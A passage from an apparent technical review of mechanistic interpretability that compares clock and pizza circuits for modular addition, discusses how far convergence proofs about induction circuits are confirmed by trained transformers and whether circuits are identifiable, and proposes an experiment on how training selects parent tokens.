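where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the attention is the ordinary learned kind, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is constant. Among one-layer models with circular embeddings, low rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks. The change was fairly sharp, and wider models needed a higher rate to become clocks. The researchers think that width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

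They used two measures to classify the networks. One, gradient symmetricity, measures whether small changes to the two numbers' embeddings affect an output score in the same way, by taking the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its value should be 1, or 100 per cent. Their example pizza network had a value of 99.37 per cent and their example clock network 33.36 per cent. However, constant attention treats both inputs alike, so the value should be near 1 at $\alpha = 0$ even if the rest of the network used a different algorithm.

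Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the right answer depends on $a - b$. It is the typical spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. There is also more direct evidence for the pizza network. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

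The two algorithms together describe only a minority of the runs. Among networks that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34 per cent of those with one layer and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers passed the test for circular embeddings. Some of the rest had embeddings on lines or more complicated curves. But a direction in the embeddings that mixes two frequencies fails the test even if every neuron uses only one frequency, so some of the rejected networks may be closer to the two algorithms than their results suggest.

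### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all use the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 9 + 5 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 or by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12.

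Placing numbers on a circle can narrow down the answer to a modular addition. If the numbers from 0 to 11 go round the circle three times, a frequency of 3, then 1, 5 and 9 land on the same point because they have the same remainder when divided by 4. A ReLU neuron that is active on one arc of the circle picks out such a group. Modulo 59, which is prime, no two numbers share a point, but an arc still picks out numbers that are neighbours on the circle. McCracken and colleagues call this group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to some candidates, and several frequencies together leave one.

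They also derive how many frequencies are enough. If the network chooses $m$ frequencies at random and adds up their cosine scores, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ when

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a margin of a tenth of the maximum score and a probability of 90 per cent, this gives five frequencies for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

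The evidence from individual neurons is also good. In the first layer of every architecture, the input to most neurons was close to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. In most settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves of this form did not reduce accuracy. In deeper transformers, some neurons in later layers also contained waves in $a + b$, which the networks without attention did not need.

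McCracken and colleagues compare the shared plan to breadth-first search, a standard graph algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, clock and pizza are two real implementations of one plan. Later that year, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputed this, arguing that the clock does not occur naturally in trained networks.

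Their argument is short. Write $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the angles of the two numbers, and suppose that a neuron's waves in $a$ and $b$ have the same phase $\phi$. Then

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi) = \cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b) - \sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)$$

The two brackets on the right are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. All neurons with this frequency therefore receive mixtures of the same two numbers, and the points these numbers define over all pairs $(a, b)$ fill a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, four numbers are needed and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock would produce a circle, on which all pairs with the same sum share a point.

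Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the neurons' inputs for one frequency, and the points formed the disc. A network that joins the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them produced the torus.

This is strong evidence against the original account of the clock, in which attention adds the angles before the neurons receive any input. It doesn't show that the whole networks are equivalent. In both published networks, the neurons responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the output scores must also depend on distance. That inference fits poorly with the high distance irrelevance of Zhong and colleagues' example of a clock. With a single circle isolated, that network's accuracy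 did not depend on $a - b$ either. Either later weights compensate for the neurons' dependence on distance, or the small part of the variance outside the disc has a disproportionately large effect. Removing that part from the neurons' inputs and measuring distance irrelevance again would help to decide between these explanations.

### What theories of training predict

Recent theories explain why training produces waves, but only for two-layer networks without attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse a network that adds the two inputs and passes the result through one layer of neurons. In their experiments, with 512 ReLU neurons and addition modulo 23, each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and its output wave had twice the phase of its input wave. The neurons covered all 11 frequencies, and the phases within each frequency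 were spread evenly.

Their theory replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes it easy to see why these features belong together. Squaring the sum of two waves with phase $\phi$ produces, among other terms, a wave in $a + b$ with phase $2\phi$. An output wave with the same doubled phase lines up with it. Averaging over evenly spread phases then removes the unwanted terms and leaves, for each frequency,

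$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the pizza score with its distance factor squared. If all frequencies contribute equally, the total has its highest peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. For 9 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer is 14 and the false peaks are at 18 and 10. He et al. call this total a flawed indicator function.

The sum also affects how researchers can classify networks. When all frequencies have equal strength, the distance factors average out, so the right answer gets the same score for every pair of different numbers. The output of a network made entirely of pizza-like neurons can therefore depend almost not at all on distance, which makes distance irrelevance a more reliable measure for a few isolated circles than for a whole network.

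He and colleagues also prove how a neuron comes to have a single frequency. At random initialization, it contains a little of every frequency, and these compete during training. The frequency that starts out large, with well-aligned input and output phases, grows fastest and comes to dominate. The theory thus predicts a family of solutions, with the random initialization determining each neuron's frequency.

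In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the input determines the order in which the network learns the waves. The experiment encoded numbers modulo 20 with a pattern of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them one at a time, strongest first. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the waves to the symmetry of the data. The statistics that drive the early gradients act as shifts around the circle of numbers, and waves are exactly the patterns that a shift changes only in phase, which for a complex wave means multiplying it by a constant. Each frequency therefore develops almost independently of the others.

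None of these results predicts whether a transformer learns the clock or the pizza algorithm. In He and colleagues' network, the inputs are summed before they reach any neuron, so equal phases and the disc follow from the architecture. The prediction that all frequencies appear also depends on the set-up. McCracken and colleagues found all the frequencies in networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings, but only a handful once they added trained embeddings or more layers. They say they do not know why.

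### Which differences survive a coarser description

Whether two networks contain "the same circuit" depends on how much detail the description includes. Reordering neurons or rotating hidden coordinates would remove none of the differences below, but describing the computation more abstractly removes several:

| Difference | Coarser description | Does the difference survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer attention in bracket models | matched pairs cancel | no, if both models are balanced |
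| Accuracy on long bracket strings | matched pairs cancel | yes, because it reflects how well they cancel |
| Which frequencies an addition network uses | positions on a circle, ignoring the order of the numbers | no |
| Disc or torus | each frequency narrows down the answer | no |
| Dependence of the scores on $a - b$ | each frequency narrows down the answer | no, but it remains measurable in the output |
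| A few frequencies or all of them | each frequency narrows down the answer | yes, as a difference in number |

Clock and pizza count as two algorithms if the description includes how the network combines two angles, but as one if it includes only how the network uses several frequencies to single out an answer. Likewise, the different circuits for look-up chains count as one algorithm only if the description leaves out the order of the look-ups.

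A coarse description is useful only if some networks could fail to fit it. "The network adds correctly" is true of every successful run but doesn't explain how any of them work. The balance condition is better because it implies that unbalanced models will eventually fail, given long enough strings, and Wen and colleagues' models did do worse on long strings. The plan that McCracken and colleagues describe also makes a testable prediction, that the number of frequencies grows slowly. But it is too coarse to test the doubled phases in He and colleagues' theory, which can be confirmed only by comparing individual neurons.

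## What a match can confirm about a proof

A match between a trained transformer and a convergence proof can support three claims. The learnability claim is that gradient descent can find the constructed circuit. The endpoint claim is that standard training usually produces that circuit. The causal claim is that training produces it for the reasons given in the proof, for example because one layer receives almost no gradient until another has formed. Most matches so far are good evidence for the learnability claim but much weaker evidence for the other two.

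### What each claim needs

One good example is enough to show that a circuit can be learned. A proof provides one for its own simplified model, and the standard attention-only transformer of Muşat and colleagues is another. The transformer's weights, rewritten in terms of tokens and positions, determine the attention scores and outputs for every possible input, so the dominant blocks are not just a small part of a larger, unexplained network. Runs that miss the circuit don't refute learnability, but they can show that it depends on the data. For example, models learned look-up chains only when training included easier examples.

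The endpoint claim is about how often training reaches the circuit, so the number of runs matters. If ten runs out of ten end in the predicted circuit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 60 out of 60, the limit falls to 5 per cent. The models also have to resemble ordinary ones, because sixty runs with one head per layer are weak evidence about models with eight.

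Even if the trained weights always matched the proof's, training might not have reached them in the way the proof describes, because different training dynamics can lead to the same weights. Testing this means changing something during training and checking whether the result changes as the proof predicts. Singh and colleagues did this by clamping parts of the circuit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) changed the data instead. It identified the training samples that most influenced induction heads in language models, then swapped such samples into the period when the heads emerged. High-influence samples from any stage of training worked better than random ones. Masking 95 per cent of the samples in that period didn't stop the heads from developing, so their sudden appearance didn't depend on special data appearing at that time.

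This fits the proofs, in which small weights grow for a long time before their product becomes large enough to affect the loss. But it would also fit almost any account of gradual growth, so it supports any particular proof only modestly.

### The circuit came before the proofs

Elhage and colleagues described the two-head induction circuit in 2021, before the convergence proofs appeared, and Chen and colleagues credit them with it. The theorists therefore knew which circuit to expect and could adjust the architecture, data and starting weights until a proof produced it. This means that finding the circuit again in a trained model adds little support for the proof's assumptions.

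The objection also applies to some of the experiments. Like Nichani and colleagues, Muşat and colleagues first trained a fuller model and then designed the simplified model for their theorem to resemble it.

Finding the circuit that a proof predicts is weak evidence for the proof if the model would probably have learned that circuit anyway. Suppose a two-layer model would learn the induction circuit with probability 0.95 if a proof describes training correctly. If the proof is wrong about training, the probability might still be 0.8, because the circuit is a good solution and there are few others. Finding the circuit then multiplies the odds in favour of the proof by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. Confirming a prediction that had a probability of 0.95 if the proof were right and 0.1 if it were wrong would multiply them by 9.5.

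The proofs do make predictions of this riskier kind. Nobody knew beforehand that the time to form an induction circuit should grow with the square of the context length, or that repeating the relevant pair should increase the circuit's gradient in proportion. However, a prediction supports a proof's relevance to ordinary training only if someone tests it in an ordinary model, and most tests so far have used the simplified model.

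*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that one sub-circuit memorises the training tasks while another learns a general method, and that the model ends up relying on whichever learns faster. The theory predicts a threshold of task diversity above which a model generalises. Giving models information about which task they were in made memorising faster and raised the threshold, as predicted. Near the threshold, 64 runs on the same training data split into two groups, as expected if the two sub-circuits learn at similar speeds.

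The experiment also used a standard architecture, with learned embeddings and separate query, key and value matrices, to test a scaling law from the theory. The law held for plain stochastic gradient descent with relative position encoding, but more sophisticated optimizers and other position encodings added effects that the theory did not capture. The law's success is better evidence for a causal claim than another picture of an induction head, but the results also show that the choice of optimizer can limit how far such a claim extends.

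### Models with little else to learn

A simplified model may learn the predicted circuit because its design excludes the alternatives. Researchers can test this by removing the restrictions one at a time and seeing when the match fails. The restrictions that seem to matter most are symmetric or pre-assigned starting weights, staged training, separate slots in the residual stream, and the absence of spare heads.

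**Starting weights.** If two heads start with the same weights and the rest of the model treats them alike, they receive the same gradients and stay the same, so neither can ever specialise in one parent. The model in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), for example, has one head that moves forward through a graph and another that backtracks from dead ends. If all the weights start at the same constant, the outcome depends on the slope chosen for ReLU at exactly zero, where the function has a corner. With a slope of zero, the backtracking head never activates in exact arithmetic. The theorem avoids this by assuming that certain weights start at different values.

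Random weights break such ties, but possibly differently in each run. For a task with two parents, failure would mean that in a noticeable share of runs, two heads copy the same parent and no head copies the other one.

Starting weights also matter for the invariant manifold of Musat and colleagues, since the only evidence that random weights move onto it is that they become aligned with it during training. Alignment can increase without the weights getting any closer to the manifold. If the part of the weights on the manifold grows from 0.01 to 1 while the rest stays at 0.1, the manifold's share of the total squared weight rises from 1 to 99 per cent. Training pulls weights onto the manifold only if the part outside it shrinks.

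When researchers trained all the layers of one-head models together, the constructed circuit still appeared, but the layers learned in a different order from the one that some proofs impose. The endpoint claim (that training reaches this circuit) therefore held, but part of the causal claim (about how training reaches it) failed. The endpoint claim could also fail if joint training later reverses a choice that staged training makes permanent, for example by restoring a parent that the mutual-information rule of Chen and colleagues dropped.

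When copied tokens share a residual stream instead of occupying separate slots, the directions that hold them can overlap. Random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions have inner products of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Muşat and colleagues' standard model and 0.125 for 64. Training can make learned embeddings overlap less than random vectors do, so only an experiment can show whether the overlap matters. One could train the same model at several widths and remove one copied token at a time. The predicted circuit would have broken down if, below some width, removing one token also damaged matching on another while the intact model's loss stayed low.

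Restricting spare heads probably does the most to make trained models look like the constructions. The duplicate heads that Singh and colleagues found are not a serious failure by themselves, since the heads in a layer could add up to the single head in the proof. A stricter test would replace the whole layer with that single head. If the output stayed the same on every input, the extra heads would be harmless copies. In Singh and colleagues' model, the output would probably change, because some first-layer heads also prepared the copied content.

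Lifting restrictions one at a time may miss failures that occur only when two are lifted together. For example, spare heads might be harmless in a wide residual stream but share functions in a narrow one. Four restrictions give only 16 combinations, and models this small take little compute to train, so researchers could test every combination.

### Several faithful circuits in one network

Even if someone lifts all these restrictions and still finds the predicted circuit, the same network might contain other circuits that pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense.

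One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, more than 45,000 in total.

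They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two formulas for XOR and then searching for groups of neurons that behave like the formulas' intermediate steps when someone changes the neurons' values. They found 159 assignments of neuron groups to steps that matched perfectly, with at least one for each formula.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so small networks trained on a single task may be an especially bad case. But these networks have no attention, and their binary inputs allow few tests of an explanation.

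Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) report something similar in GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text. (This is not the Chen of the mutual-information rule.) In their main task, the model must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for sets of connections that can do this when every other connection is set to zero, with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier result.

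They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both got every sentence right. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those in either circuit. Across nine tasks, the overlap ranged from 4.1 to 11.0 per cent. When the researchers repeated the search 20 times per task, the connections common to all 20 circuits made up about 1 per cent or less of those used in at least one, even without the penalty. They conclude that the model has no single circuit for such a task.

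That conclusion is too strong in some respects. The researchers describe the 4.1 per cent overlap as close to chance, but GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections by their count, so two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46, compared with the observed 96. Even a few shared connections can also be important. When the researchers intersected many circuits for the name task, they were left with 11 connections that gave more than 90 per cent accuracy by themselves.

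They reduced these 11 connections to a circuit of three with 86.7 per cent accuracy. It runs from the input through the first feed-forward layer to the value side of one attention head, and then to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely changed accuracy, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. The three-connection circuit has no input to the head's queries or keys, so the head presumably attends evenly to all the words. The circuit could then tell the names apart only by how often each occurs. Because the wrong name appears twice, a head that makes the words it reads less likely would lower that name more and give the right answer. If this is what happens, the small circuit passes the test with a shortcut, and its accuracy is little evidence of how the full model finds the name.

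Some of the variety among circuits also comes from testing them too loosely. With another search method, the least similar circuits for the name task shared 6.4 per cent of their connections when they only had to choose the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. Convergence proofs predict whole distributions, so researchers can apply the stricter test to them.

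Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task much closer to induction. The model sees five random words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used rare words for some circuits and common words for others, and ran three extractions for each condition.

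In the largest model, two circuits extracted from words of the same frequency shared only about 38 per cent of their connections, but they worked about equally well on each other's test data, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Connections that appeared in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions almost as much as in their own. In all but the smallest model, connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

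Previous-token heads were overrepresented in the core that all conditions shared, and induction heads were too, except in the smallest models. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the target word belonged to this core. Such heads also had stronger weight connections to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. The two-step mechanism therefore stayed the same, and the variation was mostly in the surrounding connections.

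Makou and colleagues also checked that their method can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue means "copy from the context" and another means "answer from memory". Ablation confirmed that the models used different components for the two rules. On these models, the method found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

The three studies measure different things:

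| Study | Network | What varied | Did the computation differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | tiny, without attention | subnetworks, logic gates and formulas | yes, at the level of logic gates |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues | GPT-2 | connections in the circuit | not tested directly |
| Makou and colleagues | five Pythia models | connections in the circuit | no reliable sign of it |

A researcher who finds the predicted circuit can therefore say that part of the network works as the proof describes. Concluding that the network works this way, and not some other way, requires more evidence. A proof helps by specifying the circuit in advance, which prevents researchers from picking it from thousands of candidates after the fact. But Méloux and colleagues also chose their two formulas in advance, and both passed.

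Testing individual connections would help more than testing whole heads. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, it was 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate than when they kept only the selected connections. Someone who keeps a previous-token head and an induction head intact may therefore credit the proposed circuit for connections it doesn't include.

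The strongest protection against missing another circuit is to explain all the weights, including those that should do nothing. Méloux and colleagues make a similar suggestion. Researchers can do this in small models with one head per layer, where they can inspect every block of every matrix, but these models also have the least room for another circuit.

### A test in which training should ignore a parent

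Chen and colleagues' proof predicts that, for some data, training will drop a useful parent. Few people would have guessed this from the induction circuit alone, so the prediction is a good basis for a test that could separate the endpoint claim from the causal claim.

In one example task, each sequence has 1,000 tokens from an eight-letter alphabet and its own set of random rules. Each rule maps the eight letters to eight different output letters, and no two rules give the same output for the same letter. For each sequence, the alphabet is also split at random into as many groups as there are rules, with one rule for each group. The group containing the token one place back (the near parent) determines the rule, and applying that rule to the token two places back (the far parent) gives the next token. One time in five, the next token is a random letter instead.

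In the long run, all pairs of adjacent letters are equally common, and the near parent alone carries no information about the next token. If group $g$ contains $n_g$ letters, the modified mutual information is

$$\tilde I(\text{far}) = \frac{0.64}{8}\left(8\sum_g \left(\frac{n_g}{8}\right)^2 - 1\right), \qquad \tilde I(\text{both}) = \frac{0.64 \times 7}{64} = 0.07$$

The factor 0.64 is the square of 0.8, the share of tokens that follow a rule. Changing the number of groups changes the prediction:

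| Sizes of the groups | Score of the far parent alone | Score of both parents | The proof's rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 0.24 | 0.07 | far parent only |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 | far parent only |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 | both |
| eight groups of 1 | 0 | 0.07 | both |

In every row, the other sets of one or two tokens from the last three places score lower than the winner.

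With two groups, a model that ignores the near parent and uses only the far one is left with two likely letters, and its best possible loss is 1.28. Using both parents leaves one likely letter and lowers the best possible loss to 0.80. Each pair of letters occurs about 16 times in 1,000 tokens, so a model that matches on both parents has enough examples to do much better than 1.28.

The models should be standard two-layer transformers with four first-layer heads, small random weights and no head assigned to a position. All layers should train together, from at least 60 random starts for each row of the table. As in Chen and colleagues' model, the prediction should be made at a blank position at the end of the sequence, so that the model has to fetch both parents through attention. Training their simplified model in stages on the same data would also be a useful check that the rule holds where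 the theorem applies.

Ablation then shows which parents a model uses. At regular intervals during training, the researchers would use random letters to replace what the first layer reads from one place back, and measure how much the loss rises. They would do the same for two places back. Each replacement would cover all heads at once, so that spare copies in other heads can't hide a parent's importance.

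With two groups, the results could support or contradict the proof in several ways:

- The near parent never matters and the loss stays near 1.28. This would support both the endpoint claim and the causal claim.
- The near parent doesn't matter at first, but later it does, and the loss falls towards 0.80. The rule would then describe early training correctly but not the endpoint.
- The near parent matters as soon as the far parent does. The causal claim would be wrong for standard training.
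- Some random starts end with one parent and others with both. The endpoint would then depend on initial weights that the proof fixes by assumption.

The late recovery of the near parent seems most likely. In the proof, the selector cannot change after the first stage, but in joint training the gap between 1.28 and 0.80 keeps producing a gradient.

Any account in which models learn from single tokens before pairs of tokens also predicts a late recovery, so observing one would not single out this rule. The middle rows of the table help to distinguish the two. When the groups change from 2, 2, 2, 2 to 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, the rule predicts that the model will select both parents from the beginning, while the simpler account predicts that it will still learn the far parent first. The scores are close, so small errors in the proof's approximations could blur the change. A failed prediction there would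 therefore be weaker evidence against the rule than one with two groups or eight.

Two published experiments already use parts of this design. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* combines changes to the data with 64 runs on one training set, but it tests a theory of memorising and generalising, not the selection of parents. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained 45 two-layer transformers, from 15 random starts in each of three conditions, and examined whether they track a parent that influences two other tokens. Its models have one head per layer, so they can't show how several parents are divided among heads. From each run, the experiment kept the version of the model whose predictions were closest to the exact Bayesian probabilities. That is reasonable for studying what a well-trained model does, but in a test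 of the mutual-information rule it would favour versions that use both parents and could discard the stage at which the model ignores one.
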